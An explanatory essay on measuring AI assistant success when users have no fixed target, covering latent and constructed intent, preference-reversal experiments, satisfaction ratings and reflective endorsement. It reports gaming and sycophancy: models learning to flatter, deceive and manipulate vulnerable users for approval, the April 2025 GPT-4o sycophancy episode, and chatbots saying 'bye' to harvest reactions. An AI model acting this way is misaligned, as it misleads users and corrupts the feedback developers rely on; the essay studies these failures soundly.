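# Measuring AI success when the user had no target in mind: satisfaction, endorsement, regret, reuse and comparison

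## Tasks that begin without a target

Developers usually judge an AI assistant by comparing its output with what the user wanted. This requires a target, meaning something the user wants that is specific enough to check the output against. A request to translate a letter or repair a failing program supplies one. But people often ask for help with an essay, a design or a plan for the summer with only a general direction in mind, and they work out what they want by reacting to what the assistant produces.

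*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models with simulated users whose wants take shape in this way, describes one such user. The user asks a language model to write a personal essay about a hard lesson, and the model returns a complete essay in a neutral, formal tone. It feels wrong, but the user cannot say why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what type of unique tone, and the user does not know. The next draft is too personal and emotional, and the toned-down revision is too distant. The user realises only several turns later that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

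The first draft was a personal essay about a hard lesson, so it met the standard the user could have stated at the start. It failed by a different standard, which either did not exist yet or was one the user could not identify until they read the drafts.

### Unstated, latent and constructed intent

An *unstated intent* is a target the user already has but has not expressed. For example, a writer whose magazine takes nothing over 800 words has a target length even if the prompt doesn't mention it. An evaluator can identify an unstated intent by asking the user, who already knows the answer.

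A *latent intent* is a preference the user cannot yet state but would recognise on seeing an example of it. If the essay writer's preferred tone was latent, asking the writer to describe it was bound to fail, but showing drafts was bound to work eventually. The writer would also have picked the restrained, revealing draft from any reasonable set that included it, regardless of what the other drafts were.

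A *constructed intent* is a preference created during the interaction. Suppose the assistant proposes telling the story as a letter to the writer's younger self, and the writer likes the idea and judges every later draft by it. If the assistant had proposed a courtroom scene instead, the writer might have become just as attached to that. Researchers can test for constructed intent by changing what the user sees and checking whether the preference changes with it.

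Only the test for unstated intent is easy to run. Distinguishing latent from constructed intent takes at least two conversations that start from the same point, but the user will remember the first conversation during the second. Within a single conversation, the two kinds of intent look alike because in both cases the user sees something and says it is what they want.

Existing tools mostly do not distinguish them either. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 198 papers, published between January 2016 and August 2026, on interactive AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. It sorts the systems by what each design assumes about the details a user leaves open. A detail is "underexpressed" if the user has a specific answer in mind, "indeterminate" if the user would accept some answers and reject others but forms the criteria only on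 seeing them, and "underconstrained" if any reasonable choice will do, so there is no hidden intent to find. Underexpressed corresponds roughly to unstated intent, while indeterminate covers both latent and constructed intent. The match is inexact because the review counts as underexpressed the case of a parent who knows what a toddler "getting into mischief" looks like but cannot give a camera system the criteria. On the definitions used here, that intent is latent.

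For underexpressed intent, tools propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct, ask diagnostic questions, or offer a small set of options. VIVID, for example, writes four versions of a teaching dialogue, and the instructor picks the one that fits the purpose they already had. For indeterminate intent, tools broaden the range of possibilities. CASEbot asks open-ended questions until the user has turned a vague health worry into a structured self-experiment. CoExploreDS, a design tool, generates candidate problems and solutions, and the user directs the exploration by choosing which to accept.

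Users pick from options in both VIVID and CoExploreDS, but in VIVID they do so to express an intention they already have, while in CoExploreDS picking helps them form one. Ram and colleagues call the second case "candidate steering" and argue that different candidates would have produced a different intent, which is what marks an intent as constructed. They also found that tools seldom record who contributed what, though CoExploreDS does. They warn that without such a record, users can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. Almost no system separates tentative preferences from firm ones, so most treat "maybe something more personal" as being as firm as the word limit. An evaluator generally can't tell from such a tool's logs whether the user discovered an intent or constructed it.

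Ram and colleagues coded what each system's design assumes, because a paper's description of a system cannot show what its users were thinking. Their remark about different candidates is an interpretation of how the mechanism works, not an experimental finding. They also chose the corpus for its open-ended tasks, so the many unsettled intents in it can't be used to estimate how common such intents are in everyday use.

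### Preferences that depend on how one asks

The experimental evidence for constructed preferences predates language models and comes from gambling studies. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) built pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94.

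In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates went through the pairs and chose the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a bet has a settled value for a person, he should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 (73%) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, yet 144 students never chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher. The students weren't indifferent either, because they had rated the strength of each preference as they chose, and the ratings were as high for choices they later contradicted as for the others.

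No money was at stake in those answers. In a third experiment, 14 students played for real winnings and heard their earlier answers read back before giving final ones. Six still reversed every time, and five reversed sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet in all three rounds and priced it at 400 points each time. He had priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points.

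Their explanation is that people answer the two questions in different ways. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually not far enough, and so overvalues the long shot. A person choosing has no such starting point and gives more weight to the odds. One participant said that his assessment of a bet seen alone "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". The same effect could make ratings of an assistant in one study disagree with side-by-side choices in another.

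Drawing on two decades of follow-up work, Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people facing important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions build their preferences "on the spot" rather than reading them off a master list. He compares this to a joke he takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic also argues that the way people are asked for their preferences partly shapes them.

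The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed a series of experiments to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. A later study that Slovic ran with Tversky and Daniel Kahneman looked for the cause. Only 10% of the reversals came from people with circular preferences. The other 90% occurred because people ranked the options differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. Two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can apparently acquire steadier preferences where they practise and are penalised for mistakes, but a person with one essay to write or one summer to plan gets little practice and few penalties.

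Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon et al. (2008) found that when people's preferences shifted during a decision, they drifted back to where they began within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper that surveys this literature, Kanwal and Tran (2026) add that choosing reshapes preferences most often when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. The essay writer's preferences seem to fit this description.

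Applying the gambling results to AI assistants is still an inference. In the gambling studies, the options stayed the same and only the question varied, whereas an assistant also supplies the options. This should leave more room for people to construct their preferences than the experiments did, but the experiments don't show how much more.

### Why fixed standards fail

Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, describe the standard form of evaluation, in which a model receives an input and produces an output, and the evaluator checks whether the output matches a reference, meets a rubric or satisfies a judge. This works for question answering or translation, and they do not regard it as a mistake. Newer benchmarks let a model act over many turns, but according to Xuan and colleagues, most still score whether the final state satisfies a goal.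 Both kinds of scoring require something to be fixed in advance, such as a reference or a goal.

A reference answer for the essay would be somebody else's essay. Closeness to it carries no information about whether this user would want it.

A checklist works better with unstated intent. *LifeSim* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants built on simulated users, has a judging model compare the assistant's guesses with a list of the components of the "real user intent" and score each component 1 or 0. This is sensible if the list existed before the conversation. An honest list of the essay writer's intent at the first turn would have had at most two items. A list written after the last turn might include items the assistant had introduced, and the assistant would then earn marks for agreeing with its own suggestions.

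Goal-completion scores have a different problem. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) scores advice from 0 to 3 on whether it advanced the user's stated goal, and explicitly gives no credit for advancing a related or reframed goal. This strictness is useful when someone asks how to contest a parking fine and gets sympathy instead. In the essay example, the same rule would give the formal first draft full marks. A reply that offered three contrasting openings instead of a finished essay would probably score lower, even if it got the user to the right tone four turns sooner.

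One option is to let users write the criteria. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people grading model outputs needed criteria to do so, but had to grade some outputs before they could work out what their criteria were. They added criteria as they saw new kinds of bad output, which the paper calls "criteria drift". One participant gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) points out that many evaluation tools still require users to specify criteria up front. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) saw similar drift among both domain experts and lay users, and raises the possibility that people were partly responding to the particular outputs in front of them, so the problem of latent and constructed intent arises for evaluators too.

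Even an open task has fixed parts, such as a word limit, a budget or facts that have to be right. Ordinary checks work for those parts but don't measure the rest of the task.

### When the measure trains the assistant

A poor measure does more harm if developers also train on it. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and say which is better. Developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives each response a numerical score *r*. In the common version, the model treats the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

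P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a large gap means near certainty. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model.

The formula assumes that people choose between responses according to a single number for each one. The students in the gambling experiments had no such number for each gamble, or at least had one for choosing and another for pricing. A reward model fitted to choices learns the ranking that people's choices produce, and a model fitted to ratings could learn a different one. For open tasks, Kim and colleagues also object that such training typically rewards a complete answer in a single turn, as if the first request had contained everything that mattered.

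According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people begin to optimise for it. If raters even slightly favour confident or flattering replies, training on their ratings will push the model towards such replies, and scores will rise while quality does not improve. Here, *gaming* means raising a measure without raising what it is meant to track, whether or not anyone intends it. When a task has a fixed target, an outside check can expose the gap between score and quality, as when a program that looks good fails its tests. A task without a target has no such check, and the assistant can also score well by leading the user to want whatever it can easily supply.

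### Five candidate measures

If the user had no target beforehand, a measure of success needs a standard from somewhere else. The five main candidates take that standard from different people at different times. Later regret has two rows because "regret" means a feeling in psychology and a calculated quantity in decision theory and machine learning.

| Measure | Who judges | When | Against what |
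|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | The user | During the conversation or at its end | Whatever standard the user holds at that moment |
| Reflective endorsement | The user | After time, information and thought | The standard the user holds after reflection |
| Later regret: felt regret | The user | Once consequences are known | What the user now wishes they had chosen or done |
| Later regret: shortfall regret | An analyst with a scale of value | Once the value of the options can be estimated | The best option that was available |
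| Reuse | Nobody directly; a researcher infers value from behaviour | In the hours to months afterwards | Discarding the output, or not coming back |
| Counterfactual comparison | The user, an outside rater, or a researcher comparing groups | Whenever an alternative can be shown or estimated | Another output, another conversation, or no assistance |

The user appears in most rows, but may apply different standards when rating a plan at the end of a chat than after living with it for a month. We can't tell from the measures alone which of those judgments should be decisive.

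### An invented case

A hypothetical study will illustrate all five measures. Two hundred people have a free month between jobs and ask an AI assistant to help them plan it. Half, chosen at random, get assistant X, which immediately writes one full plan and revises it on request. The other half get assistant Y, which shows three contrasting sketches, asks for reactions, and develops one with the user.

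Almost no one in either group arrives with a target beyond using the month well, though most bring some intent of every kind. A participant may have a fixed budget and a wedding to attend on the fourteenth but mention neither. She may be more tired than she has noticed, and realise she wants rest when she sees a quiet week by the sea in a plan. She may also finish the conversation determined to learn to sail, which she had never considered until it appeared in a plan. X gives her one proposal to push against, while Y gives her three that Y has selected.

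## Satisfaction at the end of the conversation

Immediate satisfaction is the user's rating of a response or conversation, given after each turn or once at the end. The simplest format is a pair of optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each response. Surveys more often use a five-point scale from "not at all satisfied" to "completely satisfied". If the user gives no rating, developers can have a program, often a language model, estimate one from signs in the conversation such as thanks, complaints or repeated requests.

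Thumbs ratings come only from users who bother to click, and a thumbs-down on a travel plan doesn't show whether the user disliked the cost or the destination. Inferred satisfaction covers every conversation, but it is a guess, and polite users may seem happier than they are.

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, and they come from the person the output is for. They are especially useful when the user's intent is latent, because a rating of a draft records whether the user recognised it as right. The essay writer could tell that each of the early drafts had the wrong tone, while an outside judge would have had to guess. For a task like this, the user's reaction may be the only direct evidence of whether a draft is right.

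A high rating can have several causes. The draft may be what the user would want however long they thought about it, or the user may have enjoyed being praised, wanted to be finished, or not known that anything better was possible.

### Ratings during and after

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished two ways of measuring how good or bad an episode was. *Experienced utility* is its quality as the person lives through it. An analyst adds up moment-by-moment ratings, so a long pain counts for more than a short one. *Remembered utility* is the person's judgment of the whole episode afterwards. According to the *peak-end rule*, this judgment roughly follows the average of the most intense moment and the last moment, and the episode's length hardly matters.

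Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier (1993) tested this in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. Thirty-two men held a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the experimenters warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the men had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one, even though it involved more pain.

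Conversations with an assistant could show the same split. Suppose the essay writer rates four successive drafts from one assistant 2, 2, 3 and 5, and rates all four drafts from another assistant 4. The per-turn averages are 3 and 4, so the second assistant scores higher. If the writer's final rating follows the peak-end rule, with the best draft as the peak, the final ratings are 5 and 4, and the first assistant scores higher.

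The final rating may not be the mistaken one. It is reasonable to give the end extra weight because the writer leaves with the last draft, whereas nothing remains of the cold water once the hand is out. But the final rating may also reflect things unrelated to the draft, such as a friendly goodbye.

### What flattery does to a rating

The best evidence that people can be pleased with a response that serves them badly comes from research on personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user excessively. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or proposed to do. Across the data, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The data included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe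 a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had ruled against every one of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

The effects on people matter more here. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, preregistering their analysis before they saw the data. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the poster in one of four forum disputes and read a reply that either backed the poster or agreed with the forum readers' verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the experiments, gives the instructions used for the live chats. One version treated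 the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

In the live chats, people who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

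Participants in the three experiments still rated the quality of the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher, and reported more trust in the model that gave them. A developer choosing between the two versions by satisfaction would have picked the affirming one in all three.

Ratings were also a poor guide to how much a reply influenced the reader. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People gave lower ratings to the replies labelled as AI, but those replies changed their judgments just as much. Participants also could not easily have corrected for flattery, because they described the affirming and critical models as objective at the same rate, according to Stanford's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

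The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. This limits the ratings in particular, since the gap between approving and disapproving replies combines a liking for praise with a dislike of blame. In the live chats, nobody had established who was in the wrong. The critical version found fault with everyone, and some of those people may have been right to rate it lower. The imagined disputes give stronger evidence on this point, at least for anyone who accepts the forum readers' verdict.

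### Why people prefer an answer to a question

Users are also more satisfied when an assistant gives them a definite answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people read 18 questions with an AI's answers and rate their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5. Some answers were true, and others were *hallucinations* (plausible but false statements), which the researchers had language models write. In four of the five groups of participants, either two or four of the 18 answers were refusals, with or without a reason.

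People were most satisfied with true answers, less with hallucinations and least with refusals. A bare refusal scored about 1.2. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no reliable difference when they were more frequent. True answers scored about three-quarters of a point higher than false ones. The group that saw no refusals gave an average score of 3.38 to a set of answers that were half true and half false, which implies a score of about 3 for the false ones.

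Participants found the false answers much more satisfying than no answer, even though they rated them about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on another five-point scale.

After the last question, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it was competent, trustworthy and useful. The five groups' ratings did not differ reliably, even though participants had given individual refusals such low scores. An evaluator with only the final questionnaire would have missed the dissatisfaction with refusals, while one with only the refusal ratings would have expected a worse evaluation of the system. The final items measured perceptions of the system's qualities rather than satisfaction with the session, so these results do not test the peak-end rule.

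Nahar and colleagues chose questions with known answers, so they could tell when a satisfied participant had received false information. Nobody can check a personal essay this way. The refusals are also only a rough stand-in for good assistant behavior on an open task, where a good assistant more often asks a question or offers a rough sketch. Like refusals, though, these responses leave the user without a finished answer at first, and there is some evidence that users rate them lower too.

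*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots already in public use, describes a model built to predict thumbs-ups. Users often gave a thumbs-up only to the concrete answer, and not to the earlier clarifying question that may have made it possible. The model therefore learned to rate long answers higher than clarifying questions.

Asking the user to think can also lower the score. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials in an online programming course where students could request hints from an AI. In the first trial, some students had to write a short reflection before they saw the hint, others wrote it afterwards, and a control group wrote nothing. Students who reflected first wrote better reflections but were less satisfied with the hints. The second trial compared open prompts with more detailed ones, and students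 given the prompts that produced better reflections were less satisfied. Immediate performance was the same across the groups, so a student could reasonably have resented the delay. For an essay or a summer plan, however, thinking about what one wants is much of the task.

### What happens when developers train on ratings

Training on ratings can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. Suppose two replies are equally good, but one is more flattering and raters choose it 55% of the time. Under the formula for reward models given earlier, the flattering reply's score is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The usual form of RLHF maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the penalty has a weight β. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the fully trained one favours the flattering reply by odds of

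e^(0.2/β) to 1.

With the raters' preference fixed at 55 to 45, the odds are about 7 to 1 when β is 0.1 and about 55 to 1 when β is 0.05, which allows more drift.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of amplification mathematically and identifies a bias in the people comparing responses that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. The bias can also come from automated judges, which score responses against a written rubric. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment with such judges. If the rubric expressed supportiveness as validation, deference or avoiding conflict, training against it could make the model more agreeable. The paper makes this claim only about rubrics of that kind, not about all training on warmth or courtesy.

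In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, which were also language models. The trained models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get that approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. An average satisfaction score or a spot check of typical conversations could easily miss this. The study showed that training on feedback could produce this behavior, but not how often it would happen with real people.

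A large-scale case followed on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

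OpenAI explained the failure in a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its training combines several reward signals with different weights, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post-mortem doesn't measure how much the thumbs data contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs data alone causes sycophancy.

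The testing also failed. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which the company gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those comparisons used thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company was therefore using thumbs both to train the model and to check it, and a model that had learned to please people would naturally pass. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy. It went with the positive user signals over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

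Later work with real users has found cruder kinds of gaming than flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to produce responses that would earn a "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. The models began saying "bye" more often, and in one example a model said goodbye at every turn. They also ended about half as many responses with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help. People tend to leave a heart as they sign off, so the models had learned to imitate the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

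The *CharacterFlywheel* developers had a similar problem, as their users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so the signal rewarded flattery. Still, ranking versions of the chatbot by predicted thumbs-ups gave largely the same results as ranking them with the team's separate preference model. After an experiment with training directly on user signals failed, the developers kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. This seems a sensible use of satisfaction data, because a rough signal can help choose among a few reasonable responses even when maximising it would be unsafe.

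### How a finished draft can end the search

When a task has no target, no outside check exposes these kinds of gaming, and the assistant can also raise its score by keeping the user's standard low. A satisfaction rating reflects how well the output meets the standard the user holds at that moment, and in these tasks users form much of that standard by seeing alternatives and working out what is wrong with them. If the assistant offers one fluent, finished draft with nothing obvious to correct, the user may stop there.

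A person decides whether to ask for another draft by weighing the likely improvement against the effort. Someone who has seen only one draft has little basis for estimating that improvement. Polish makes the estimate harder, because a finished document looks less open to change than a rough sketch. Even without any flattery, the essay writer might have accepted a slightly warmer first draft, sincerely rated it 4 out of 5, and never discovered the restrained but revealing version.

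The refusal study suggests that some people are more prone to this than others. Before the task, Nahar and colleagues measured participants' *need for cognitive closure*, the desire for definite answers over ambiguity. The gap in satisfaction between true and false answers was 0.67 points among people high in this trait and 0.84 among people low in it. The high group also rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that sometimes did. Such users might be quicker to settle for a draft that looks finished, but the study did not vary how finished an answer looked, and it used factual questions, which are very different from essays.

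Stopping at an early answer is often right. Someone who would be happy with any decent birthday message loses nothing by taking the first, and an assistant that insists on three options wastes their time. A high rating for a quick, polished answer is therefore not in itself evidence of gaming the rating. But a user who needed nothing more and a user who never learned what else was possible can both give the same high rating.

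### X scores 4.4 and Y scores 4.0

Suppose the two hundred people planning a free month rate their satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Assistant X, which writes one full plan straight away, averages 4.4 out of 5. Assistant Y, which offers three sketches and develops one with the user, averages 4.0.

If everyone answered, the 0.4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 × √(2/100), or about 0.13, and the gap is about three times that. Because the researchers assigned people at random, they can also attribute the gap to the assistants rather than to differences between the people who chose each one. If the scores had come from an optional button that only 30 people in each group pressed, the standard error would be about 0.23, and the same gap could easily be due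 to chance. Those 60 people might also differ from the ones who didn't press it.

People were more pleased at the end of their conversations with X, and this deserves some weight because Y may have chosen three dull sketches or asked for more effort than a month off warrants. A developer who dismissed the result because users don't know what is good for them would need evidence for that claim.

The scores do not show that X wrote better plans, because the assistants had shaped people's standards differently. People in the X group judged their plan against whatever they could imagine, while people in the Y group had also seen two other sketches and given them up. A participant who has just learned that she wants rest may give a fairly quiet plan a 4 because she can now imagine a quieter one. If X had given her the same plan before she noticed how tired she was, she might have given it a 5.

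Some of the missing information is easy to get. The researchers could check whether each plan fits the participant's budget and leaves the fourteenth free for the wedding. A participant who never mentioned the wedding, and did not notice that the plan puts her on a boat that day, could still have given X a 5. Ratings after each turn would show whether satisfaction with Y fell at the sketches and recovered later, or whether people still liked its final plan less. Neither check would show how the X group would have rated their plans after seeing Y's three sketches.

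## Endorsement after reflection

A satisfaction rating records what the user thinks as the conversation ends, before she has checked whether the plan fits the rest of her life or thought of other ways to use the month. *Reflective endorsement* means that she still supports the result after she has had time to learn more and think it over.

To measure endorsement, the researchers have to give a participant the facts that bear on her plan, let her change it, and then ask whether she stands by it. Asking for another score out of 5 two weeks later is not enough, because the participant whose plan puts her on a boat on the day of the wedding may still not have noticed, and will score the plan from memory. Endorsement may also differ from the score. A participant might give her plan a 3 because she had hoped for more, yet keep it because nothing better fits her budget. Someone else might give a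 5 and drop the plan after learning what the ferries cost.

Philosophers and economists have long used what people would want on reflection as a standard, but mostly for people who already want something and may be mistaken about it. It is less obvious that the standard works for a user who had no earlier desire that reflection could correct.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of endorsement in 1971. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do a certain thing, and a *second-order desire* as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person has a *second-order volition* if she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also want that craving not to move her to smoke. Frankfurt calls someone who doesn't care which desires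 move them a "wanton".

On this account, a person endorses a plan if she wants to act on the desire behind it, even if that desire is new. The participant who first thought of sailing during the conversation can ask herself whether she is glad to be moved by that wish, so the test works without an earlier target.

Second-order desires are a less useful check for small things. The essay writer can want a restrained tone without having any view about wanting it. The second-order desire may also be as new as the first-order one. If the assistant talks admiringly about adventurous people while it proposes sailing, a participant could come away wanting to sail and wanting to be the kind of person who sails. Her second-order desire wouldn't be an independent check on the first, because the assistant would have prompted both.

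### What a better-informed self would want

Another family of theories ties what is good for a person to what she would want if she knew more. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her. Many philosophers, including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, have therefore looked to informed desires instead of actual ones.

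Railton's version treats the fully informed self as an adviser and asks what that self would want the actual, uninformed self to want. A LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88 explains the need for an adviser with the example of a person who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her would already know them and have no desire to look. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" views.

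These theories handle latent intent well. Sobel supposes that he has no desire for pineapple now but would love it if he tasted it. Pineapple could still be good for him even though he doesn't desire it. The participant who sees a quiet week by the sea and realises that she wants rest is in a similar position.

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should want to improve the desires first. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and charging the battery would not make the watch more accurate. The objection seems especially strong for a task without a target. If there was no fact about which essay the user wanted, it is hard to say what the user would get closer to by thinking more.

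Sobel replies that people can be right or wrong about what each option would be like. Someone running a careful ice-cream tasting cleanses people's palates between flavours and varies the order so that they learn what each one tastes like, and can do this without any prior idea of their favourites. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is for the option as the person imagines it, not as it is. This answer doesn't depend on an earlier desire. It also suggests that before asking users for their endorsement, researchers should give them facts about what living with the result would be like, not arguments for wanting it.

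Sobel's earlier paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), had raised serious difficulties for the informed adviser, which the LessWrong essay counts as four objections. The first is that a person has a different informed self at each moment, and these selves may give conflicting advice. The next two concern how one adviser could come to know every possible life. Some lives may be impossible to judge without living them, and living one can spoil a person for another. Someone who has had many kisses, for instance, can't find out what a particular one would have been like as a first kiss. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, then remember them all at the end, but Sobel doubts that suddenly remembering a life is enough like living it, and he thinks the process might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to perfection might regard the actual person's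 life as too limited to be worth living.

Rosati adds two objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. First, the adviser may lack authority over the actual person, because the adviser has to feel things that person may be unable to feel. Someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Second, no adviser could appreciate all the options equally. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness changes the person who would be judging.

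Most of these problems are less serious when the question is how to spend one month. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only if the adviser knows everything about the options, and that an account based on what the person herself can know could avoid them. An endorsement survey takes this more modest approach. Researchers give a page of facts to the actual person, whose authority over her own month is not in doubt, and ask for her judgment.

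Conflicting judgments remain a problem, because a user may endorse an essay after a week and disown it after a year. Earlier experience also affects judgment, since a writer who has read five drafts can't go back and read the first as someone who has seen no others.

There is also more than one way to inform or improve a person's judgment. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists several, including full information, vivid imagining of the facts, and long argument between different perspectives. If the user's intent was latent, careful versions of these methods should mostly lead to the same draft. If it was constructed, they could lead to different drafts, and there would be no earlier desire to judge them against.

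### "As judged by themselves"

*Nudges* steer people's choices without taking options away. Examples include reminders and automatic enrolment in a pension that employees can leave. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler say that nudges should aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this standard easy to apply when people already know what they want. In one example, Luke wants to take his heart medication but sometimes forgets, and he is glad to get his doctor's text messages. The standard is also fairly easy to apply when people know they lack self-control. In another example, Ted wishes he had never started smoking, quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets, and is glad. In both cases, approval afterwards confirms that the nudge served a desire the person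 already had.

Mary has no such desire. Her health insurance starts her on a "Bronze" plan, which is cheap but covers less, and she prefers it. In a parallel world it starts her on a "Gold" plan, which costs more and covers more, and she prefers that one. Thomas can't decide whether to have a risky operation, so he follows his doctor. The doctor stresses how much he has to lose by refusing, and Thomas agrees to the operation. In a parallel world the doctor stresses how much he has to lose by agreeing, and Thomas refuses.

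Mary and Thomas will say they are better off whichever way they are nudged. Sunstein accepts that their approval can't settle which nudge to use, but argues that requiring approval still rules some nudges out. For example, an employer who moved the salads to the front of the cafeteria would fail this test if the staff then disliked their lunches. To choose among the nudges that pass, he suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice. The second method could help with insurance, where many people face the same options, but it is not much use for a personal essay, because the tone most writers choose doesn't show which tone a particular writer should use.

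Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, reads Thaler and Sunstein as taking a person's own preferences, "purified" of mistakes, as the standard of correctness. But behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of the alternatives, so there may be no such preferences to recover.

Assistants X and Y could be related in the same way as Bronze and Gold. If every participant endorsed whichever plan they got, the researchers would learn that neither assistant had done badly, but not which had done better. Endorsement can distinguish the assistants only if some participants reject their plans.

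### Kanwal and Tran's formal version

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran treat reflective endorsement as a limit on what an AI system may do while it tries to improve a person's well-being. They represent the whole interaction as a *trajectory*, τ. This is the sequence of states of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the system's actions and the way it presents them, from the start until a final time T. The person's preferences at that time are θ_T. The requirement is

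D_refl(τ; θ_T) < ε_refl.

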